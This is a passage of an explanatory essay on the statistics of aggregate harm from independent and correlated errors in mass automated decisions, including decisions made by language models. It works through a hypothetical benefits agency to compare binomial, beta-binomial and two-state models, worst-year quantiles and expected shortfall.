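# Aggregate harm from correlated and independent errors in mass automated decisions

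## What does it mean for errors in mass decisions to be independent or correlated?

Automated systems grant or refuse benefits, screen job applicants and hold back suspicious payments. They make very large numbers of these decisions, and some are wrong. A system's average error rate determines how many wrong decisions to expect in a year, but how far the number can rise in a bad year depends on whether the errors are independent, each occurring for its own reason, or correlated, meaning they tend to occur together. Statisticians have studied this difference since the nineteenth century, first in population records, and the same arithmetic applies when a language model makes the decisions.

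A hypothetical benefits agency decides a million claims a year with one model, making one decision per claim with no human review. Real agencies come fairly close to this, though the two examples here are more complicated. Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, awards child benefit, maternity grants and some student aid without human input, but it uses fixed legal rules, not machine learning. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported complaints by US Department of Veterans Affairs employees that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

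A decision is an error, or a failure, if it differs from the one that the law and the true facts require. The per-case error rate, p, is the long-run average probability that a single decision is wrong. The number of decisions in a year is n, and total failures are the number of those decisions that are wrong. In the running example, n is 1,000,000 and p is 0.1%, which would be a very good record. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* gives the payment error rate of SNAP, the American food-aid programme, as 10.62% in fiscal 2025, about a hundred times higher. That rate measures overpayments and underpayments, so it is not quite a per-case error rate. Counting failures is the place to start, although it treats a late payment and a wrongly cancelled pension as equal, which they plainly are not.

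Total failures vary from year to year even if the system does not change. The variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between a year's total and the long-run mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is measured in failures. A quantile, the level that a stated share of years stays at or below, is more useful for describing bad years. By convention, the "worst year" is the 99.5% quantile, the total that only one year in 200 exceeds.

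### A year of independent errors

Errors are independent if knowing that one decision was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was. If each of n decisions also has the same probability p of being wrong, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

The mean is np. For the variance, score each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. One such score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, where a covariance measures how far two scores move together. Independence makes every covariance zero, so only the first part survives:

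variance of total failures = np(1 − p)

With a million decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the agency should expect 1,000 failures. If the errors are independent, the variance is 999 and the standard deviation is about 32. The distribution is approximately normal, so its 99.5% quantile lies 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. This means that only about one year in 200 would have more than about 1,080 failures, 8% above the average. An appeals office staffed for 1,000 mistakes could probably handle 80 more without anyone outside the agency noticing.

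The comfort comes from size. The mean grows in proportion to n but the standard deviation only in proportion to its square root, because in a large collection of independent decisions a run of bad luck in one place tends to meet good luck in another. At the same 0.1% error rate:

| Decisions a year | Expected failures | Standard deviation | As a share of expected failures | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
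| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 32% | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% | about 1,080 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 0.3% | about 100,800 |

A small office that expects ten failures a year could have almost twice that many in a bad year, but a national system a hundred times the size of the running example would rarely have a year much worse than usual if its errors were independent.

Correlation limits this shrinking. Maindonald's *Use of the Beta-binomial for Modeling Dose-Mortality Data* gives the rule for deaths among fruit-fly larvae in cold storage. If each larva in a replicate dies with probability π, and the fates of the larvae have correlation ρ, then the variance of the share that die cannot fall below ρπ(1 − π), however many larvae there are. At a correlation of 0.1, the variance for 90 larvae is already within 10% of that floor, so adding more larvae barely reduces it. If errors on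 claims were similarly correlated, more claims would likewise do little to steady the agency's yearly error rate.

Correlation does not change the expected total number of errors. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this for repeated attempts by a language model in *When More Sampling Hurts*, and the same proof applies to claims, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are independent. If each of n decisions has probability p of being wrong, the expected total is np. Suppose a model makes no errors in 999 years out of 1,000 and in the remaining year gets every one of its million claims wrong. Its long-run average is 1,000 failures a year, the same as for the agency with independent errors, although nobody would regard the two as equally safe.

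### Three correlations with one name

AI researchers use the term "correlated errors" for several different quantities, and a high value for one does not by itself show whether the others are high or low.

A model's errors can be correlated across repeated answers to the same case. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge, ten times per item, whether a candidate answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. On the part of their benchmark where half the candidate answers were right, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. An agency that hopes to catch mistakes by asking its model ten times and taking the majority would therefore mostly get the same mistakes again. But the agency issues one decision per claim, and how consistently the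 model answers one claimant's case has no bearing on whether another claimant's case goes wrong in the same year.

Correlation can also mean that different models tend to fail on the same case. Researchers measure this in more than one way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) counts how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the ordinary correlation between two models' error scores on the same set of false statements. In its worked example, one model accepts 10% of the false statements and the other 5%. If the errors are independent, the models share errors on 0.5% of the statements. If the worse model also makes every error the better one makes, they share errors on 5%, ten times as many, though each model's accuracy is unchanged.

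If the agency buys a second model to check the first, and an error gets through only when both models make it, then how much the check lowers p, the error rate per case, depends on how correlated the two models' errors are. A pair with overlapping blind spots has a higher p than a pair without them, and so a higher expected total of errors. This is consistent with the rule that correlation leaves the expected total unchanged, because that rule holds p fixed and concerns correlation between claims, not between models. For a given p, the pair's errors may still be independent from one claim to the next, in which case their yearly total follows a binomial distribution.

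Correlation between errors in different cases directly widens the spread of a year's total. This correlation, written ρ, is between the failures of two different decisions made in the same year. It ranges from 0, when errors are independent, to 1, when either all decisions fail or none does. Each pair of decisions adds a covariance that would be zero if errors were independent, and a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs. For n decisions, correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which can be large even when ρ looks negligible.

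An experiment in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) suggests what could link two unrelated claims. It resembles the agency's situation, with one pass over a set of benchmark questions in place of a year. Ali points out that a single model's knowledge is fixed. A question that needs a missing fact is therefore hard on every pass, so the missing fact cannot make two questions succeed on the same passes and fail on the same others. Only something the questions share within a pass can do that. In twelve runs, Ali gave every answer its own random seed (the number that starts the sampler's stream of random choices) and detected no tendency for questions to fail together. In one further run, all the questions in a pass shared a seed, and in two others they shared a prompt with the same worked examples. In all three, groups of questions succeeded and failed together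 far more than chance would explain.

The positive results are more informative than the null ones. Ali used small models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and his test reliably detects a correlation of about 0.025 only when there are enough questions of medium difficulty. With 43 such questions, it missed a correlation of that size about half the time. Much smaller correlations matter over a million decisions. Still, the mechanism seems right, and it has obvious counterparts in an agency, where every claim in a given month passes through the same prompt template and software version.

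### Why hard cases do not by themselves make bad years

Systematic errors are not necessarily correlated. Suppose the agency's model misreads every claim that involves income from two countries. Anyone who finds one error can predict the next, but it doesn't follow that the yearly total of errors must vary widely.

A model that fails on every two-country claim does not necessarily produce a more variable total than one that fails at random. Suppose two-country claims make up 0.1% of all claims and the model handles every other claim correctly. The total number of failures is then the number of two-country claims that people file. If each incoming claim has a 0.1% chance of being one, independently of the rest, that number is binomial with the same n and p as before. The agency again expects 1,000 failures, with a standard deviation of 32 and a worst year of about 1,080. The model's behavior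 is not random here, but the arrival of two-country claims is, so the total has the same distribution as if the model had failed on each claim at random with a probability of 0.1%.

The prediction that seemed to prove correlation relies on knowing the next claim's type. If the error rate is known, someone who hears only that claim 17 failed learns nothing about claim 18. An agency unsure of its model's error rate would revise its estimate after each failure, and its forecast should be wider because of that uncertainty, but actual errors would not vary more from year to year. The number of claim types and the differences between their error rates don't matter, as long as types arrive independently and in stable proportions. Each claim then fails with the same overall probability, which is the average of the types' error rates weighted by how common they are.

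If the mix of claims is the same every year, differences in difficulty even reduce the variation in the total number of errors. According to MathWorld's *Poisson Trials*, the variance for independent trials whose probabilities differ is np(1 − p) minus n times the variance of the individual probabilities. If exactly 10,000 of the million claims are hard, and the model gets each of those wrong with probability 10% and never fails on the others, the expected total is still 1,000. The variance drops from 999 to 900 and the standard deviation from 32 to 30, which is too small a difference to notice. If there are exactly 1,000 two-country claims every year and the model fails on all of them and no others, the variance is zero and the agency makes exactly 1,000 mistakes every year.

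In the 1870s, the German statistician Wilhelm Lexis worked out when yearly social statistics vary more than draws of balls from an urn would. Later writers named three types of series after his analysis. In a Bernoulli series, the probability is the same throughout, which is the binomial case. *The Lexis Theory* (2013), a textbook chapter, defines a Poisson series as one in which probabilities vary from trial to trial within a set, but every set contains the same collection of probabilities. The agency with exactly 10,000 hard claims each year is an example. In a Lexis series, the probability is constant within each set but changes between sets, as if each year's balls came from a different urn. Of the three, only the Lexis series has yearly totals that vary more than the binomial model predicts.

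Lexis concluded that real social data seldom meet the conditions for a Bernoulli series. According to Heiss's encyclopedia article *Lexis, Wilhelm*, Lexis was partly reacting against earlier statisticians such as Quetelet, who had asserted with little evidence that social statistics are stable from year to year. An agency that computes a worst year of 1,080 from a single measured error rate also assumes that the rate is stable from year to year.

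It is easy to confuse hard cases with bad years when using published figures. From logs of Llama 3 models solving mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between attempts at the same problem. These figures reflect the spread of difficulty, since two attempts at one problem tend to agree because the problem is easy or hard for both. Using 0.4 as ρ for the agency's year would therefore be a mistake, and would give a standard deviation of about 20,000 failures instead of 32. Bay and Yearick separately measure run-to-run dependence, meaning how far the success rate on a given problem shifts when someone runs the model again. For one small Llama model, over five sessions of 500 problems, they estimate it at about 0.0007. This is some evidence that a model behaves similarly from one session to the next if the model and its settings stay the same, but it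 doesn't apply to a year in which the agency updates the model or the claims themselves change.

Those are what widen the spread of the total. Suppose some feature of the software makes the error rate 0.05% in half of all years and 0.15% in the other half. The long-run rate is still 0.1% and the expected total is still 1,000, but yearly totals cluster around 500 and 1,500, with hardly any near 1,000. The standard deviation is about 500, and the worst year has about 1,590 failures. The correlation between errors is 0.00025, a hundredth of the smallest correlation Ali's test could reliably detect.

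This can happen even if the model doesn't change. If two-country claims, on which the earlier model always fails, make up 0.05% of claims in some years and 0.15% in others, perhaps because a new treaty brings more cross-border workers into the scheme, the totals have exactly the same distribution as with the unstable software. A systematic fault widens the spread of totals, and so produces bad years, only when the mix of cases changes.

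Batches also make the number of failures vary more from year to year, even when neither the error rate nor the long-run mix of claims changes. If two-country claims come in groups of 50, because employers file for their whole workforce at once, the agency should expect 20 such groups a year, or 1,000 failures. In a one-in-200 year, chance alone will raise that to 32 groups, or 1,600 failures.

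## How much does a small correlation add to a year's failures?

If the errors on the agency's million claims have a correlation of one in a million, the variance of the yearly total is twice what it would be with independent errors. The calculation uses the same scores as before, 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

### Adding up the pairs

If the scores of two decisions differ from the mean score, p, by a and b, their total differs from its own mean by a + b, and the square of that difference is a² + b² + 2ab. The averages of a² and b² are the two variances, and the average of ab is the covariance, so the variance of the total includes the covariance twice. With n decisions, the square contains n terms like a² and n(n − 1) terms like ab, because each of the n differences multiplies each of the other n − 1.

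Every variance is p(1 − p). A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Here both standard deviations are the square root of p(1 − p), so every covariance is ρp(1 − p). Adding n variances and n(n − 1) covariances gives:

variance of total failures = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the variance inflation factor, which survey statisticians call the design effect. They need it because people in one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing four of them gives less information than interviewing four strangers.

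Bay and Yearick show that the formula stays exact for any pattern of correlations, provided ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of claims and every decision has the same error rate. It can therefore be used even if claims from the same week are closely correlated and claims from different seasons hardly at all.

The sum of the variances is proportional to n, but the sum of the covariances is roughly proportional to n². The sums are equal when (n − 1)ρ = 1, so once ρ exceeds about 1/n, correlation contributes more to the variance than independent chance does. For the agency, this threshold is a correlation of one in a million, which raises the standard deviation from 32 failures to 45. A correlation of one in 10,000 raises it to about 320, and one in 1,000 raises it to about 1,000, as large as the expected total.

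If one claim is known to have failed, a correlation of ρ raises the chance that any other claim in the same year also failed from p to p + ρ(1 − p). When p is 0.1%, a ρ of 0.001 doubles that chance to 0.2%, while a ρ of one in a million raises it only to 0.1001%. An auditor comparing pairs of claims would not notice the smaller increase, even though that correlation doubles the variance of the year's failure count.

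People who test AI systems usually leave such correlations out, often with good reason. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sends a model the same prompts many times and treats each answer as an independent trial. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that shared model state or temporary server problems could correlate the answers, which would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. In a test of 1,000 answers, a correlation of one in 100,000 adds only 1% to the variance. Over a million decisions, the same correlation multiplies the variance by 11. Assuming independence can therefore work well for a test but greatly understate the variance over the year that the tester wants to predict.

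The damage can also be expressed as an effective number of decisions, which is n divided by the variance inflation factor. Bay and Yearick show that this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.001, the agency's million claims are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, so its yearly error rate varies as much as that of an office that handles 1,000 claims and expects one failure a year, but could easily have none or two. Credit analysts have used this idea. HKUST's *Mixture models for modeling default correction*, a set of university lecture notes on loan defaults, describes how the rating agency Moody's would treat a pool of 60 bonds, some from the same industries, as 36 larger bonds that default independently.

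The same arithmetic appears in work on AI agents that act together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of such models could not bring the variance below 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about one half. This floor is like Maindonald's for fruit-fly larvae, but it comes from different models facing the same scenario, so it is not an estimate of ρ.

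### A random error rate followed by independent errors

The variance formula requires only the relationship between errors in pairs of claims, but it doesn't give the probability of a year with 5,000 failures. To calculate that, the agency needs a description of how all million errors depend on one another. A theorem by the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti gives a simple way to describe this dependence.

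The theorem assumes that decisions are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any sequence of right and wrong outcomes depends only on how many are wrong, not on which ones. Someone who knows nothing about the individual claims has no reason to think that failures on claims 17 and 18 are more likely than failures on claims 3 and 90,000, so for that person the decisions are exchangeable, though not necessarily independent.

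De Finetti proved that an exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if an error rate were first drawn at random from some distribution and every decision then failed or succeeded independently at that rate. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, writing in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, finds this remarkable because a mere judgement that order doesn't matter implies that one should reason as if an objective chance were at work. The agency can therefore treat a correlated year as a mixture, with one error rate drawn for the year and a million independent decisions made at that rate.

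Once the rate is given, nothing links one claim to another. The correlation arises because both claims share the rate. If the year's rate is r, two claims both fail with probability r². Averaging r² over all possible years and subtracting p² gives the covariance, and the average of r² minus the square of the average of r is simply the variance of the rate. Dividing by p(1 − p) turns the covariance into a correlation:

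ρ = variance of the yearly error rate / [p(1 − p)]

In the earlier example of unstable software, the yearly rate is always 0.0005 above or below its mean. Its variance is therefore 0.00000025, and dividing this by 0.000999 gives the correlation of 0.00025 quoted there. HKUST notes that for large n, practically all the variance comes from the rate. At ρ = 0.001, the agency's total has a variance of about a million, of which the random outcomes of individual decisions within the year contribute only about 1,000.

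De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever, but a year has only a million claims. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the resulting error in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). For yes-or-no outcomes, if the observed decisions are part of a longer exchangeable sequence, treating them as a mixture misstates the probability of any event by at most four times the ratio of the shorter sequence's length to the longer's. If the agency's million claims could be part of an exchangeable sequence of 400 million, no probability would be off by more than one percentage point.

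The mixture model can't reproduce a year in which failures are negatively correlated, because its correlation comes from the variance of the error rate, and a variance can't be negative. The earlier example, with exactly 1,000 two-country claims every year, is such a case. The total never varies. Seen in random order, the year's claims are exchangeable, but each failure leaves one fewer to come, so their correlation is slightly negative, at −1/(n − 1). Menssen and Rathjens (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, dismiss negative correlation among laboratory rats as biologically implausible, because it would mean that one rat's tumour makes tumours in the others less likely. It is possible for an agency, since intake quotas exist. Using the mixture model there is harmless, though, because it overstates the variation, predicting a standard deviation of at least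 32 when the true value is zero.

### Real variation or ignorance

The rate may be treated as random because it changes from year to year, or because it is the same every year but the agency doesn't know it. Probability applies in both cases. When a coin has landed but is still covered, we give it a 50% chance of being heads even though the result is fixed.

If the agency's uncertainty about a fixed rate has the same distribution as the real year-to-year variation in another agency's rate, both agencies should forecast the same range of totals for a single year.

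Over ten years, it makes a large difference whether the failure rate is drawn afresh each year or is fixed but unknown. Suppose ρ = 0.001 and both agencies expect 10,000 failures in a decade. The standard deviation of the ten-year total is about 3,200 if the rate is drawn afresh, because good and bad years partly cancel, and about 10,000 if it is fixed, because nothing cancels. With a fixed rate, "one year in 200" is a degree of belief. It means there is one chance in 200 that the rate is high enough to put this year over the mark, and if it is, most other years will come close to the mark or go over it too.

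Experience reduces uncertainty about a fixed error rate. The essay *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* illustrates this with marbles from an urn, where someone who has drawn mostly red ones rightly expects more red. An agency that could recognise its errors would know a fixed rate to within a few percent after one year of a million claims. If the rate itself changes every year, last year's count is much less useful for predicting the next one.

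### The beta-binomial year

To get a worst year out of the mixture, the agency must choose a distribution for the error rate. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which lives between 0 and 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β. Its density at a rate r is proportional to r^(α−1) × (1 − r)^(β−1). Drawing the rate from it and then letting decisions fail independently gives the beta-binomial model. The manual page for a statistical program, Lesnoff and Lancelot's *Beta-Binomial Model for Proportions* (2024), sets out the relations compactly:

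p = α/(α + β)

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

probability of exactly k failures = C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of n, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The variance matches the one derived above. Solving the first two equations for the parameters gives α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With an error rate of 0.1% and ρ = 0.001, α is 0.999 and β is about 998. With α so close to 1, the density of the error rate is highest at zero and falls almost exactly exponentially. Half of all years have fewer than about 700 failures, and one in ten has about 100 or fewer. But a third of all years exceed 1,080, which was the one-in-200 year when errors were independent. The one-in-200 year now has about 5,300 failures, and the one-in-1,000 year about 6,900. Because the average is still 1,000, the extra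 years with very many failures must be balanced by extra years with very few, so such an agency would look excellent most of the time.

A manager who knew only that the standard deviation was 1,000 might add 2.58 standard deviations to the mean, as for the binomial year, and expect a worst year of about 3,600 failures. The beta-binomial model puts about one year in 36 above that level. The distribution is skewed, with a long tail of years with many failures, and subtracting 2.58 standard deviations from the mean would give a negative number of failures. Menssen and Rathjens tested this kind of shortcut for toxicologists, who check whether the number of sick animals in a new control group falls within the range expected from earlier studies. In their simulations, limits set at the mean plus or minus two standard deviations failed to give the intended error rates. They found that skewness grows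 as the underlying rate approaches zero, so the problem is greater for systems with low error rates.

The parameters α and β can also be read as counts of past failures and successes, because in Bayesian statistics each observed failure adds 1 to α and each observed success adds 1 to β. If someone tests a model on 999 claims, sees one failure and knows nothing else about the model, their beliefs about its failure rate should roughly follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 998. An agency that relies on a test of that size is about as uncertain as the example assumes, even if its model never changes.

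De Finetti's theorem does not require a beta distribution, but statisticians like it because it is flexible and makes the sums easy. In *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, Young-Xu and Chan (2008) quote J. G. Skellam's 1948 remark that in most cases it could be used "as a convenient approximation". They fitted it to the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects in each of 41 groups taking an antifungal drug. In one group none of 186 patients stopped, and in another 10 of 83 did. The fit gave α = 1.24 and β = 34.73, for an average rate of 3.4% and a correlation of about 0.027. A shape close to the agency's therefore occurs in real data, although these were separate studies with different patients and not successive years of one system. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* notes that other models of correlated failures can match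 the same mean and variance and still differ in the tail.

### What ρ means for the error rate

Few managers could say whether their system's error correlation is nearer 0.001 or 0.00001. Many could at least make a guess at how much its error rate moves from one year to the next. Let c be the standard deviation of the yearly error rate divided by its mean, so that c = 10% means a rate that typically strays from its average by a tenth. The variance of the rate is then c²p², and putting that into the formula for ρ gives:

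ρ = c²p/(1 − p)

For rare errors p is small, so ρ is small even when the rate swings wildly. At an error rate of 0.1%, ρ = 0.001 corresponds to c = 100%: the standard deviation of the rate is as large as the rate itself. At an error rate of 10%, the same ρ corresponds to a swing of only 9.5%. The beta-binomial model gives the following for the running example:

| Error correlation ρ | Swing in the error rate c | Variance inflation factor | Standard deviation | Worst year |
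|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | about 1,080 |
| 0.000001 | 3% | 2 | 45 | about 1,120 |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 11 | 105 | about 1,290 |
| 0.0001 | 32% | 101 | 318 | about 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,001 | 1,000 | about 5,300 |
| 0.01 | 316% | 10,001 | 3,160 | about 21,000 |

At the threshold of one in a million, the error rate varies by 3.2%, exactly as much as the yearly count would vary through luck alone. Most organisations would struggle to keep their error rate that stable, so the binomial model is probably the exception for a system of this size.

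Medical researchers have run into the same gap between the two measures. Some trials assign whole villages, not individuals, to a treatment, and their planners need to know how much villages differ. They can express this as a correlation between people in the same village or as k, the spread of village rates divided by their mean, which corresponds to c. Biggs, Challenger and colleagues (2025), in *Characterisation of between-cluster heterogeneity in malaria cluster randomised trials*, calculated both from the data of 24 trials. Where fewer than 10% of people had malaria, k often exceeded 0.7 even when the correlation was near zero. Anyone who looked only at the correlation would have thought the villages much alike. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends the correlation for yes-or-no outcomes unless the proportion of people with the outcome is very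 small.

The choice matters when someone borrows a correlation from one setting for another. Bay and Yearick measured a run-to-run correlation of 0.0007 for a small Llama model, close to the 0.001 in the example. That model answered about 27% of its attempts correctly, and at that success rate, a correlation of 0.0007 means a swing of only about 4% between sessions. If the same correlation held for errors at a rate of 0.1%, the swing would be 84% and the agency's worst year would have about 4,400 failures. If the 4% swing held instead, the worst year would have about 1,140. The measurements don't show which is right, though a model that was so steady on hard problems seems unlikely to have an error rate that nearly vanishes one year and doubles the next, unless the model or the claims it handles change.

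An agency with a few years of reliable counts can estimate c directly. Suppose it finds 700, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,300 failures in five successive years. Their standard deviation is 200, so their variance is 40,000. Because variances add, the agency can subtract the part due to chance within each year, which is only about 1,000. That leaves a swing of about 20%, or a correlation of 0.00004, and gives a beta-binomial worst year of about 1,600. The estimate is fragile, however, because there is a 77% chance that five years won't include a one-in-20 year.

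Estimates of k are even less reliable when counts are small. In *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011) simulated births whose outcomes were all independent, so that the true k was zero, and then estimated k as they would from real data. The estimates were much less reliable for maternal deaths, which they set at 3 per 1,000 births, than for newborn deaths, at 40 per 1,000. Making the groups larger improved the estimates more than adding groups did. An office with ten failures a year has the same problem, because chance alone makes its count vary by 32%, which could easily be mistaken for an unstable error rate.

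Guessing is also unreliable, even for experienced researchers. Biggs and colleagues compared the values of k that malaria researchers assumed when planning their trials with the values later found in the data. The planners guessed too low in 29 of 40 comparisons for surveys of infection, and in 11 of 19 for yearly counts of new cases. An agency's managers would probably guess too low as well if asked to estimate c.

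### Correlation inside small batches

A correlation far larger than 0.001 can do far less harm if it is confined to small groups. Suppose the million claims come in 20,000 batches of 50 similar cases, with each batch perhaps covering one employer's workforce. Errors have a correlation of 0.7 within a batch and are independent between batches. If one claim in a batch fails, each of the others has a 70% chance of failing too. That is alarmingly high, and an auditor would find the pattern quickly.

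For such groups, the design effect depends on group size, not the total number of cases. Pagel and colleagues give it as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 50 claims per batch and a correlation of 0.7, it is 1 + 49 × 0.7, or about 35. The standard deviation of the yearly total rises from 32 to about 190, and the worst year rises to roughly 1,500 failures. Even a perfect correlation within batches would multiply the variance by only 50.

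The general formula gives the same answer when applied with the average correlation between pairs of claims. Each claim shares a batch with 49 others and is uncorrelated with the remaining 999,950, so the average over all pairs is only about 0.00003. A system-wide correlation of 0.001 is 700 times weaker than the correlation within batches, but it produces a standard deviation more than five times as large because it applies to every pair.

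How the two compare depends on the size of the system. The table shows the standard deviation as a share of expected failures, at the same 0.1% error rate:

| Decisions a year | Independent errors | Batches of 50, ρ = 0.7 inside each | All decisions linked, ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 188% | 105% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 19% | 100% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 100% |

In an office that makes fewer than about 34,000 decisions a year, correlation within batches adds more to the variation in yearly failures than the weak system-wide correlation does. Above that volume, the system-wide correlation adds more. Batches reduce a million claims to the equivalent of about 28,000 independent ones, but the total still becomes steadier, relative to the number of claims, as more batches arrive. With a shared error rate, growth soon stops making it steadier.

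If an agency's errors have the strong correlation inside batches and its overall rate also swings by 100% from year to year, the two variances add, and the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 1,017, compared with 1,000 without the batches.

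## Do the same error rate and correlation always give the same worst year?

The same error rate and correlation can give very different worst years, because they fix only the average and variance of the yearly total, not the rest of its distribution. With p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.001, the beta-binomial model gives the agency a worst year of about 5,300 failures. Other models with the same values give about 1,050 or nearly 15,000.

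### Ordinary years and bad years

The simplest alternative has only two kinds of year, ordinary and bad. Let w be the probability of a bad year, and d the gap between the error rates of a bad year and an ordinary one. The average rate is the ordinary rate plus wd. The variance of the rate is w(1 − w)d², for the same reason that a single yes-or-no score has variance p(1 − p). A correlation of ρ requires this variance to equal ρp(1 − p), so:

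d = √[ρp(1 − p) / (w(1 − w))]

ordinary rate = p − wd

bad rate = p + (1 − w)d

Suppose each year has a 1% chance of being bad. Then d is the square root of 0.000000999/0.0099, or about 0.01005, which is 10,050 failures in a million decisions. An ordinary year has 1,000 − 100 = 900 failures, and a bad year has about 10,900. On average, two years in 200 are bad and one of those two is worse than the typical bad year, so the agency's worst year has about 10,900 failures, twice the beta-binomial figure.

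If bad years have a probability of only 0.1%, the gap d grows to 0.0316, an ordinary year has about 968 failures, and a bad one has about 32,600. But the worst year, measured as a one-in-200 total, falls to about 1,050. Bad years are now rarer than one in 200, so this figure describes an ordinary year with some bad luck (968 plus 2.65 standard deviations of 31). It is lower than the 1,080 of an agency with independent errors because the average has to stay at 1,000, so the many failures in rare bad years mean slightly fewer in ordinary ones.

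### What the quantile leaves out

A quantile marks where the worst 0.5% of years begin but doesn't measure how bad they get. Expected shortfall is the average total over those years, so it also reflects how bad they are.

In the beta-binomial model the tail is nearly exponential, and years with more than 5,300 failures exceed that number by about 1,000 on average, so the expected shortfall is about 6,300. If bad years have a probability of 1%, the worst 0.5% of years are the worse half of the bad ones, and they average about 11,000 failures. If bad years have a probability of 0.1%, the worst five years in every thousand include one with 32,600 failures and four unlucky ordinary years with about 1,060 each. Their average is (32,600 + 4 × 1,060)/5, or about 7,400. This last agency's quantile is about a fifth of the beta-binomial agency's, but its expected shortfall is somewhat higher.

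Banks call the quantile "value-at-risk" and have met this problem before. Frey and McNeil (2002), in *VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks*, give an example with 50 bonds. Each costs 95, pays back 100, and has an independent 2% chance of paying nothing. One investor buys 100 units of a single bond and another buys two units of each. At the 95% level, the quantile for the single bond is a gain of 500, because its 2% chance of default is smaller than the 5% that the quantile leaves out. For the spread portfolio it is a loss of 100. The single bond therefore looks safer by this measure, although it has a 2% chance of losing the entire stake of 9,500. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, reverses the order, at 3,500 for the single bond and about 190 for the spread portfolio.

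Frey and McNeil worry less about portfolios that happen to look like this than about managers who optimise against the quantile, because those managers will seek such portfolios out. An agency could do the same without meaning to. Suppose a fault adds 10,000 failures to an ordinary total of 900, and better release checks cut its probability from 0.6% a year to 0.4%. The worst year drops from about 10,800 failures to about 1,000, although the fault is just as large as before and still two thirds as likely. Expected shortfall drops from about 11,000 to 9,000, which seems to reflect the improvement more fairly.

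A quantile for a combined total can also exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose two agencies run unrelated systems, and each has a 0.4% chance of such a fault. Each reports a worst year of about 1,000, so a ministry that oversees both might plan for 2,000. But the chance that at least one of them has a fault is 0.8%, which is above the 0.5% mark, so the worst year for the two together is about 11,800. The expected shortfall of a combined total is never more than the sum of the separate ones, provided one averages over exactly the worst 0.5% of years.

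Expected shortfall also has a weakness: it averages together very different years. The agency with the 0.1% fault has either about 1,000 failures in a year or about 32,600, never anything like 7,400. An appeals office staffed for 7,400 would be mostly idle in nearly every year and overwhelmed in the year the fault occurs. Averaging over the worst 0.1% of years instead would give 32,600 for this agency, 11,100 for the agency with the 1% fault and 7,900 for the beta-binomial one. The share of years chosen for the average therefore matters about as much as the choice between a quantile and an average.

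### Shocks that strike many cases at once

The two kinds of year can be interpreted as years with and without a common shock. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, worked out the mathematics for machine parts. In their model, two components are exposed to three independent streams of shocks. One stream destroys only the first component, one only the second, and one both at once. Each component's failure rate is the sum of the rates of the two streams that can destroy it. Someone who watches a single component can learn that sum but not how much of it comes from the shared stream, which determines how often both components fail together.

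The per-case error rate hides the same thing. Suppose each claim goes wrong independently with probability a, and in some years a shock also causes each remaining claim to go wrong with probability s. The error rate is then a in a quiet year and a + (1 − a)s in a year with a shock, which is the two-rate model again. For the 1% fault, s is about 1%. The extra failures could also be concentrated in a few days. At about 2,740 claims a day, a faulty update that made every decision wrong would cause the 1% fault's 10,050 extra failures in less than four days. It would take eleven or twelve days to cause those of the 0.1% fault.

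### Conditions that get gradually worse

In other cases the shared influence varies by degree. The standard model of this kind comes from lending, where the state of the economy makes all borrowers somewhat more or less likely to default. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, assumes that a loan defaults if the borrower's assets fall below its debts, and converts each borrower's assets into a score with a standard normal distribution. A claim has no assets, so only the mathematics applies to the agency, but one can imagine a hidden score for the margin by which the agency's model gets a claim right.

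Each score has a shared part Y and a part of its own, Z:

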